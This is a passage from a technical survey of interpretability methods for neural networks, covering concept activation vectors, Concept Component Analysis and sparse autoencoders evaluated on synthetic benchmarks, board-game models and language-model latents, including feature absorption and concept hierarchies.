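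*Navigating Neural Space* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, includes a clearer exception. On brightened x-rays, a ResNet-18 reached 74% with the best CAV and 67% with the difference of means. It suggests that other useful signals may have correlated with brightness, which is when the difference of means goes wrong.

Pahde and colleagues recommend using the difference-of-means vector to test or change how a network uses a concept, and the vector of classifier weights to decide whether an image contains the concept.

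### Learning both directions as a pair

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, developed a method that jointly learns a detecting direction and a writing direction for each concept, without labels. The method groups the vectors for image patches into clusters, with each patch belonging to only a few, and uses each cluster's detector as a detecting direction. People then name the concepts by checking where each detector responds against annotated images.

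The method builds on a known formula for the writing direction, in which *x* is the activation vector and *z* is the detector's output:

writing direction = cov(*x*, *z*) / var(*z*)

In the stripes example with unrelated brightness, the formula gives the correct writing direction, (1, 0), when applied to the detector (1, −1). But it gives (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees off, when applied to the poor detector (1, 0). Errors in the detector carry over to the writing direction, which is a reason to train the two together.

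Doumanoglou and colleagues also want to find concepts that the network uses, not just ones that are present, so they add a loss that matches points where the detectors are undecided with points where the network's prediction is undecided. The method recovered the true pairs in synthetic data. In real image networks, its directions often scored substantially better on interpretability than those from principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions of greatest variation. The true writing directions in these networks are unknown, so we can't tell from the scores whether the method found them.

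### Different layers, related concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three other ways a CAV can differ from what its label suggests. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they could control which properties occur together.

Concept activation vectors from two layers are consistent if adding one in the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other in the later layer, for every input. A ReLU between the layers usually makes this impossible. Suppose the earlier vector raises a unit's value by 2. If the value was 1, the next layer receives the full increase, but if it was −3, the ReLU outputs zero both before and after, so no single vector in the later layer can match both effects.

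In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues could not find a fully consistent pair of vectors for stripes in two layers, even when they optimised the later layer's vector directly, but the ordinary CAVs were more consistent than random ones. Exact consistency is a strict standard, so failing it doesn't show that the layers represent unrelated things. Inconsistent TCAV scores are a bigger practical problem. Classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested, but stripes appeared to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely when TCAV was applied to the penultimate layer, and appeared to have no effect when it was applied to earlier layers.

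Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement between concepts by training networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity became slightly positive. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, the two CAVs were almost as similar as separate CAVs trained for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarities, so a CAV for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green".

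In the version of the dataset where only triangles could be red, the TCAV score suggested that red made the class "striped triangles" more likely, although the class doesn't depend on colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. But the network could have used red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes, since every red shape in that dataset is a triangle. Testing it on red squares would help show whether it did.

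A concept activation vector (CAV) can also encode where a concept appears in an image. Nicolson and colleagues trained some CAVs on images with stripes only on the left, and these vectors had nearly all their weight in the units for that side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the scores for left-side stripes were high, while those for right-side stripes often didn't differ significantly from the scores for random vectors. A user can therefore check whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. But if the examples happen to show the concept in only one place, the CAV will represent the concept in that place rather than the concept in general.

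They recommend computing CAVs for several layers, checking the similarities between related concepts, and mapping where in the image each vector has its weight.

### Log-probabilities of concepts in language models

In the stripes example, the activations are a sum of writing directions, each multiplied by an amount. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, argue that in a language model these amounts are logarithms of probabilities. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate the text, and that each concept has a limited number of values. If *f*(*x*) is the model's last-layer representation of a text *x*, their theorem is

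*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*z*ᵢ | *x*)] + *b*

The bracket contains the log-probability of every value of every concept *z*ᵢ, given the text. The matrix *A* and the vector *b* are the same for all texts. Each column of *A* is a writing direction.

A text's position along a concept direction reflects how certain it is that the concept applies, not how much of the concept the text contains. If a sentence is in the past tense with probability 0.9, the log-probabilities of "past" and "not past" differ by 2.2. At 0.99, they differ by 4.6.

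Because a language model scores each token by an inner product with *f*(*x*), the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities is linear in *f*(*x*). By Bayes' rule, the same difference equals a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of combinations of concepts, plus some other terms. With enough tokens, one can solve these equations for *f*(*x*). Besides assuming that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities, Liu and colleagues need three conditions:

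- The token vectors must differ in enough directions to solve the equations.
- The text must almost completely determine the concepts. The log-probability of a combination is then roughly the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts.
- The probabilities of the concepts given a single token must hardly change from one token to another.

Liu and colleagues use the third condition to show that an unwanted term shrinks to zero, but by the lemma they rely on, the term containing the concepts' log-probabilities also shrinks to zero. The proof therefore doesn't show that the linear mixture is larger than the terms it leaves out.

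The second condition was tested with linear probes trained on 27 concepts, such as singular versus plural. In models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the remaining uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits per concept. But the theorem requires all the concepts to be nearly certain at once. Even 0.1 bits each could add up to 2.7 bits over 27 concepts, and a model represents many more concepts than these.

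If the theorem holds, a linear probe can isolate one concept only if it responds to that concept's writing direction and is perpendicular to all the others. In the stripes example, which has two signals in two dimensions, (1, −1) does this. If we add a third signal along (0, 1), a stripes detector would have to be perpendicular to both (1, 1) and (0, 1), and only the zero vector is. So when concepts outnumber dimensions, a probe can generally read one of them only approximately, or only on texts where the interfering concepts don't vary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem identifies concepts only up to a linear mixture. Recovering individual concepts requires a further assumption, such as that few are active at a time. They don't know whether *A* meets the conditions for this to work.

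Their method, also called Concept Component Analysis, makes that assumption. It learns, without labels, a linear map from *f*(*x*) to estimated log-probabilities, with a penalty that favours few probable concepts per text. To evaluate it, they matched each of the 27 concepts with one learned feature and compared the feature's values with the output of a probe trained on word pairs such as "accept" and "accepted". The average correlation for one of the best versions was 0.73 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.81 in one with 2.8 billion. Chance may account for part of the correlation, because each match was chosen from 32,768 features and one concept had only four word pairs.

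## Sparse autoencoders tested on data with known directions

Computing a concept vector from examples requires naming the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled vectors, and people try to name the directions afterwards. Nobody knows the true directions in a trained language model, so researchers test SAEs on synthetic vectors built from directions they chose. Some SAEs reconstruct most of each synthetic vector while finding almost none of the directions used to build it.

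### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that each vector *x* is a sum of a few directions from a list much longer than the number of dimensions, as in superposition. The SAE tries to learn this list. Its encoder computes an activation for every latent, or dictionary entry:

*z* = *σ*(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

Its decoder then adds up the latents' directions *d*ⱼ, each multiplied by its activation:

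*x̂* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b*

Training adjusts the matrix *W*, the directions *d*ⱼ and the biases *b* and *c*. The function *σ* sets most activations to zero. In the original version it is a ReLU, and training minimises

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, reduces the number of active latents but also shrinks the activations that remain. If a single latent with activation *z* reconstructs a feature with a value of 1, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + *λz*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Most later variants avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active latents directly.

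| Variant | Which latents stay active |
|---|---|
| ReLU | All those with a positive value, while the L1 penalty pushes most values to zero |
| TopK | The *k* largest values for each input |
| BatchTopK | The largest values across a batch of inputs, *k* per input on average |
| JumpReLU | Values above a threshold that training sets for each latent |
| Matryoshka | Usually the same as BatchTopK, but the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on must each rebuild the input alone |

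The Matryoshka loss sums the reconstruction errors of these nested groups, which encourages the SAE to put common, general concepts in the earliest latents.

### Scoring recovery

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the data. It is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average vector and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs the data perfectly. It doesn't depend on whether the latents' directions are the true ones.

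If the true directions are known, one can compare them with the learned directions using cosine similarity. Suppose the true directions are A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an SAE has learned P = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Q = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| | Latent P | Latent Q |
|---|---|---|
| True direction A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| True direction B | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, score each true direction by its cosine with the nearest latent. P is nearest to both, so the scores are 0.80 and 0.96, with an average of 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, match each latent to at most one true direction and choose the pairs with the highest total cosine. Q then has to match A, and the average falls to 0.78. This average, which they call the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is stricter because one latent can't be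 matched to two features.

A cosine threshold turns these scores into a count of recovered directions. A latent halfway between two orthogonal features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a threshold of 0.8 excludes it.

A latent with the right direction may still activate on the wrong inputs, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector of its closest true feature and compute its F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects), and it equals 1 only if both are perfect.

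### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, one for each feature. To make each input, they switched every feature on or off at random, gave the active ones slightly varying strengths, and added up their directions. On average, 20 features were active. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

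In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature appeared in one in 16 inputs and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

| Variant | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three variants that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With uneven frequencies, all four explained about 71%.

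In the equal-frequency setting, TopK found the directions that training under the other constraints missed, and neither the data nor the architecture explains the difference. TopK learned without labels from the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. It also has the same decoder and the same kind of linear encoder as a BatchTopK SAE, which could therefore have held the same dictionary.

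Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit for every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK's limit doesn't fit the data especially well, though. TopK always uses 20 latents, while by the formula for the data, the number of active features usually varies between about 11 and 29. BatchTopK can follow this variation.

A rough calculation shows that random directions, unrelated to the true ones, can come close to an explained variance of 67%. The calculation uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each input activates the 20 directions with the largest inner products, each in proportion to its inner product. With so many directions to choose from, some always point roughly toward the input. The 20 selected have an average cosine of about 0.28 with the input and together explain about 63% of the variance.

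The argument from TopK doesn't extend to uneven frequencies, because no variant recovered most of the directions in that case. All four found mainly the most common features, although Matryoshka missed some of these and found some moderately common ones instead. The rarest features may have appeared too seldom to learn. An SAE can also leave them out with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

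Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success here as an artefact of the simplified data and don't treat it as a reason to recommend TopK. When they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones in real language models, TopK did no better than the other variants.

### A larger and less tidy benchmark

Features in real data are not independent. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, imitates this dependence with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and generates each input in three steps.

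1. They draw one random number per feature, with correlations between features, and switch on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make the most common features active in 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%.
2. They apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A child such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is, at most one child of a parent can be active at a time, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger.
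3. They add up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength.

On average, 34 features are active. Each direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a language model with 2 billion parameters.

They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have far fewer latents than there are true features. An SAE this small can't recover every feature perfectly. Training also favors latents that mix several features, since a mixture can lower the average error more than a pure direction does.

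Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had similar, intermediate scores. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting came close to a perfect F1.

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train logistic regression probes on the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, so the vectors contain nearly all the information needed to detect each feature, and a linear readout can extract it. This is weaker evidence against the SAEs than TopK's success was. The probes had labels and a tuned threshold for each feature, so their performance doesn't show that a method without labels could do as well.

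Korznikov and colleagues ran their four variants on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. The recovery score here is the average cosine similarity between true and learned directions after nearest-neighbor matching.

| Variant | Explained variance, *k* = 20 | Recovery, *k* = 20 | Explained variance, *k* = 100 | Recovery, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
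| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so the papers disagree mainly about Matryoshka, which is first in one and last in the other. The papers use different scores and training settings, so their numbers are hard to compare. One likely cause of the disagreement is that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso separately applied to each nested group their own loss term for reviving "dead" latents, which almost never activate. They found that this improved Matryoshka SAEs, especially when few latents could be active. Whatever the cause, a variant's rank on this benchmark seems to depend heavily on how it is trained.

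Which variant performs best also depends on the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary much more widely, the original ReLU variant had the best MCC.

### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well with the wrong directions

The clearest split between reconstruction and recovery came from Matching Pursuit, a variant that chooses its latents one at a time instead of all at once. It starts with the whole input as the remainder *r* and repeats two steps:

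- find the latent *d* with the largest inner product with *r*
- replace *r* by *r* − (*d*·*r*)*d*, which removes the part of *r* that lies along *d*

After *k* rounds, the reconstruction is the sum of everything it has removed. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, this variant explained the most variance, but its MCC and F1 scores were poor.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping 16,384 features, which increased the overlap between the directions. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other variants explained less of the variance. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap between features to lower the error without learning the features.

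The two steps make this possible because each round corrects earlier mistakes. If the first latent is wrong, the remainder isn't a true feature, and the next round looks for any latent that happens to fit it. Such a fit is easier to find in fewer dimensions. For a random remainder, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. An encoder that chooses every latent in one pass can't correct its mistakes this way, so it benefits more from the right dictionary.

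Correlated features can cause a milder version of the same effect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, most SAE variants explained more variance, but their F1 scores fell slightly. This fits earlier findings that SAEs mix correlated features into one latent.

### Letting latents compete

Repeated inference can also lead to the right dictionary. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced BeFOND, which has no encoder. It starts with a low probability that each latent is active and then revises all the probabilities together over many steps. In each step, a latent's probability rises if its direction matches the input and falls if other probable latents already account for that match.

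Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a lawn that rain or a sprinkler can wet, next to a roof that only rain can wet. For a wet lawn, the table gives the probabilities when the roof is wet and when it is dry.

| | Rain, roof unclear | Sprinkler, roof unclear | Rain, roof wet | Sprinkler, roof wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 29% | 29% | 96% | 3% |
| BeFOND | 23% | 23% | 97% | 2% |
| Best one-pass encoder | 22% | 14% | 96% | 6% |

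If the grass is wet, a wet roof makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, because rain would explain both. Latents with overlapping directions can compete to explain an input in the same way, but a one-pass encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the input. Vafaii and colleagues prove that no function of such a sum can equal the exact probability of a latent whose direction overlaps another's, unless every overlapping direction is parallel to it. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU, and also BatchTopK and Matryoshka once their thresholds are fixed. It doesn't cover TopK, where each latent's activity depends on the values of all the others. This may partly explain why TopK did so well on Korznikov and colleagues' data, but neither paper tests this.

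BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates to correct for how often each feature is active. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature active in a fraction *ρ* of inputs contributes to the average update in proportion to *ρ*, so on a benchmark where frequencies range from 40% to 0.05%, the slowest part of the dictionary would take at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the rescaling cancels the factor of *ρ* exactly in an idealised case, where the latents' activity is fixed and its statistics match the model's assumptions. Adam, the algorithm that trains most SAEs, reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

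In their tests on SynthSAEBench, BeFOND had a higher MCC than every other method they tried, at every level of overlap. Its MCC fell only modestly as the overlap grew, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell sharply. Their averages over three runs with 4,096 latents were:

| Dimensions | BatchTopK, MCC | JumpReLU, MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 768 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 384 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

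For scale, random directions in 768 dimensions would have an MCC of about 0.15. Much of BeFOND's advantage comes from the competition between latents. In 256 dimensions, a version without interaction between latents had an MCC of 0.28, and letting overlapping latents suppress one another raised it to 0.69.

Vafaii and colleagues also gave each method 16,384 latents, one for every true feature. BeFOND again had the highest MCC and was best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features. This result is relevant to Korznikov and colleagues' uneven setting, where every variant missed the rare directions, although the rarest features there were more than 100 times rarer.

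The benchmark suits BeFOND in one respect, because the method treats each feature as either on or off and the features' strengths in this data vary little. Vafaii and colleagues also switched off the rule that makes a child's strength follow its parent's, which reduced the variation further. BeFOND's lead might shrink on data with more variable strengths. It also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

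### When a sparse dictionary is identifiable

Without a sparsity constraint, the data don't determine the dictionary, because the dictionary can offset any invertible change to the activations, as in word embeddings. Sparsity rules out most of these changes, since they usually turn a few non-zero activations into many.

Even when the dictionary is known, more than one list of activations may reconstruct the same vector exactly. If two different lists, *z* and *z*′, do so with *k* active latents each, then *D*(*z* − *z*′) = 0, where *D* is the matrix of directions, and *z* − *z*′ has at most 2*k* non-zero entries. This can't happen if every set of 2*k* directions is linearly independent. Korznikov and colleagues' data meet this condition, because any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are independent. Given the true dictionary, an input with 20 active features therefore has only one exact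 reconstruction from 20 latents.

The word "exact" matters because an SAE that explains 67% of the variance is far from exact. Suppose two latents have directions with a cosine of 0.9. Activating only the first or only the second gives two vectors just 0.45 apart, although they share no active latents. If the SAE's typical error is larger than that, we can't tell from the reconstruction error which latent was active.

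The classical remedy is the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − *δ*)|*z*|² ≤ |*Dz*|² ≤ (1 + *δ*)|*z*|²

for every sufficiently sparse *z*, with a small *δ*. Lists of activations that are far apart then produce vectors that are far apart. For the two directions above, *δ* would have to be at least 0.9.

An SAE's accuracy also depends on how it reads the activations. Shi and colleagues report that recovering every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width (number of dimensions) nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features, while sparse optimisation, which searches for the best sparse list for each input, requires a width proportional to the number itself, up to a logarithmic factor. For 20 active features, the square is 400, well above the 100 dimensions in Korznikov and colleagues' data. This comparison is rough because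 it ignores constant factors, but it suggests that TopK could find the right directions there and still misjudge which are active.

### What "Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders" proves

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, end with almost the same dictionary and the same activations, up to order and sign. Researchers can test this on real models because they don't need to know the true directions. Near identifiability is necessary for recovering those directions, since two runs with different dictionaries can't both be right, but it isn't sufficient, because all the runs could learn the same wrong dictionary.

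Their first theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the activations. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the dictionary includes (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and two latents may be active. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both reconstructions are exact and equally sparse, but they have no latents in common.

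The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. In the proof, all the directions lie in a *k*-dimensional space, where *k* is the number of active latents. A trained SAE's dictionary is much more spread out, although smaller groups of its latents could still have this problem.

The second theorem gives conditions that rule it out. If two SAEs meet all of them, their dictionaries and activations nearly match, and the differences shrink to zero with the reconstruction error. The main conditions are:

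- Each SAE rebuilds every input with a very small error.
- The restricted isometry property holds for the latents that are active on any two inputs taken together. This is easier to satisfy and to measure than the classical version, which covers every possible combination.
- Latents occur in varied combinations. For every latent, some pair of inputs has only that latent in common, and no two latents always occur together.
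- The activations of each observed combination vary in enough ways to span all of its directions.

When Nelson and colleagues translated their proofs into the proof-checking language Lean, they found that the original version of the last condition was too weak, so they corrected it and repaired the argument.

The theorem requires a very small error. With 40 active latents and the best possible *δ*, the error can be at most about 0.7% of the length of the largest input under the paper's formula, and the constant in the proof makes the real limit far smaller. Nelson and colleagues' SAEs for a small language model have errors of about 40% of an input's length. The theorem therefore identifies which properties help but guarantees nothing about any SAE they trained.

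### Testing the remedies

Nelson and colleagues changed TopK in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one latent can represent both ends of a direction. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty for violating the isometry condition. iSAE-ME then replaces the one-pass encoder with five rounds of refinement.

They trained each version from several random starts, on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both datasets have 768 dimensions, and each SAE had 4,096 latents with 40 active. In the table, "directions" is the average cosine between the matched latents of two runs. "Active latents" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

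| Version | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active latents | Pythia: error | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

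TopK's low agreement on Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data doesn't contradict its success in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The features in Nelson and colleagues' data can be negative or positive, but TopK allows only positive activations, so it would need two latents for each of the 4,096 true directions, or 8,192 in all. The same variant can therefore perform very well or very poorly depending on the synthetic data used to test it.

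The figures measure how closely runs agree with each other, not with the true directions. But when two runs of iSAE-ME agree this closely and reconstruct noiseless data almost perfectly, both have very probably found the true dictionary.

On the synthetic data, AbsTopK learned similar dictionaries across runs, but the active latents often differed. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the one-pass encoder with a slower search that chose latents from the same dictionaries, agreement on active latents rose from 0.487 to 0.914. The encoder was therefore the main source of the disagreement in that case. On Pythia, the same search lowered agreement from 0.631 to 0.398.

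The remedies only partly carried over to the language model. AbsTopK improved agreement between runs, although its error was slightly higher than TopK's. The isometry penalty improved agreement for the slower search but not for the SAE's own encoder. iSAE-ME, which was nearly perfect on the synthetic data, had the lowest reconstruction error of the four SAEs on Pythia but the lowest agreement between runs on both measures. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training rather than to the design of the encoder.

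## Sparse autoencoders compared with human-named concepts in trained models

Researchers first judged sparse autoencoders for language models by reading the inputs that activate each latent. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer. They reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that many latents looked monosemantic, meaning that each responded to only one concept, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held that latent at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

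This evidence mostly concerns the latents' precision. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, point out that few studies had measured recall. Reading the examples that activate a latent most strongly can't reveal the cases it misses. Shi and colleagues add that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

To measure recall, people must first name a concept and label where it occurs. Such tests can also show that a concept is *split*, meaning that several latents each detect part of it and together detect all of it.

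### Chess and Othello boards

In a board game, the list of concepts can be exact. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small transformers trained to predict moves, one on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves as input, but linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from their activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each model and compared the latents with every possible fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", of which there are 768 in chess and 128 in Othello.

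Karvonen and colleagues scored sparse autoencoders in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score of the best latent for each fact, averaged over all the facts. Board reconstruction combines latents. For each latent, they listed the facts that were true at least 95% of the time when it was active. On new games, they predicted the pieces listed for any active latent and compared the result with the real board, again using F1.

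| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two scores suggests that most of these concepts are split across multiple latents. A latent with no false positives has an F1 of 0.48 if it detects about a third of a fact's occurrences. Many such latents, each active in particular configurations of pieces, can together recover most of the board. The remaining gap in chess, 0.85 against 0.98, reflects information that the high-precision latents do not capture.

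The low coverage is mainly due to the dictionary, because the probes recover the listed facts almost perfectly from the same vectors. But the list may also be partly to blame. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that detects a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Because the list only describes single squares, this latent doesn't count towards coverage, even if the model uses threats as concepts in their own right.

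### A latent for words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues chose a concept that anyone can label, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with text such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activations at the word itself. They then compared linear probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models.

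In one autoencoder, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It activates on most words that begin with S but is exactly zero on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, activates instead.

Latent 1085 also supplies information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the probe direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

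In absorption, the latent for a narrow concept takes over part of the direction of a broad one. The broad concept's latent then has exceptions that nobody can predict from its label. Ordinary splitting is less harmful. In another autoencoder, "starts with L" is split into one latent for lower-case words and one for capitalised words, and a probe that uses both detects the letter much better than either latent alone.

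### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the model represents the feature "starts with S" by (1, 0) and the feature "short" by (0, 1). The word "sun" then has the vector (1, 0), and the word "short", which has both features, has the vector (1, 1). The obvious dictionary uses the two feature directions.

In the absorbing dictionary, the first latent's direction is still (1, 0), but the second's is (1, 1). The first latent computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short", and the second computes ReLU(*x*₂), which is 1 only for "short". Both dictionaries rebuild every word exactly, but their L1 penalties differ. The table assumes that 5% of inputs are the word "short" and 20% are other words that start with S.

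| Input | Share of inputs | Activations, separate latents | Sum | Activations, with absorption | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5% | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Other words with S | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| All other words | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 0.25 |

The saving equals the share of inputs that contain both features. There is still a saving if the second direction has length 1, because the second latent then needs an activation of 1.41 on "short", less than the total of 2 for separate latents. A direct limit on the number of active latents also favors absorption, because one latent is active on "short" instead of two.

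Chanin and colleagues prove the general version, in which any degree of absorption keeps the reconstruction perfect and more absorption always lowers the penalty. The proof compares only dictionaries of one form, so it doesn't show which dictionary training will produce. They also trained a small autoencoder on four features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when the features were independent. When one feature could occur only with another, it learned the absorbing dictionary for that pair and recovered the other two features correctly.

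Absorption becomes partial if the strength of the broad feature varies. In one run, the main latent was 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and 0 when the broad feature fell to 0.75.

The first latent in the example has the correct direction, (1, 0), so comparing directions alone would count it as recovered, but it fails the placement test because it misses some examples of its concept. The second latent is distorted because its direction is 45 degrees from that of "short". The model represents both features separately, so the errors come from the dictionary, specifically from the sparsity that its training rewards.

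Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including their own autoencoders for two other language models, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over.

### Broad and narrow concepts

Absorption can affect any broad concept that contains narrower ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of broad and narrower concepts in six types of sparse autoencoder trained on image models. They linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was nearly always active when the child was, as "tennis" should be for "tennis racket".

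On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the ordinary TopK variant produced a hierarchy of about 2,100 latents, a third of the dictionary. Most of it was only two levels deep. A Matryoshka variant that nests its limits on the number of active latents produced a larger and deeper hierarchy, with about 3,300 latents, more than 1,100 of them at the third level or deeper. The Matryoshka variant described earlier, which nests groups of latents, reduced absorption but mostly learned broad concepts. Matching Pursuit produced no hierarchy on CLIP because its training makes similar latents unlikely to activate together.

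Grandien and colleagues also identified a softer form of absorption, in which parent and child are both active but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. The parent's value then no longer measures how clearly its concept is present, although a yes-or-no test would still detect the concept. This happened even in a variant designed to activate a parent whenever one of its children is active. The hierarchy imposed in that variant also had little meaning, and many children were broader than their parents.

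The main trends were the same for three quite different image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problems to autoencoder training. But one odd grouping seems to come from the model. On CLIP, a latent for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables among its children. CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for several of these things and places them close together, so a dictionary that groups them describes the model correctly.

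### Concepts that lie on curves

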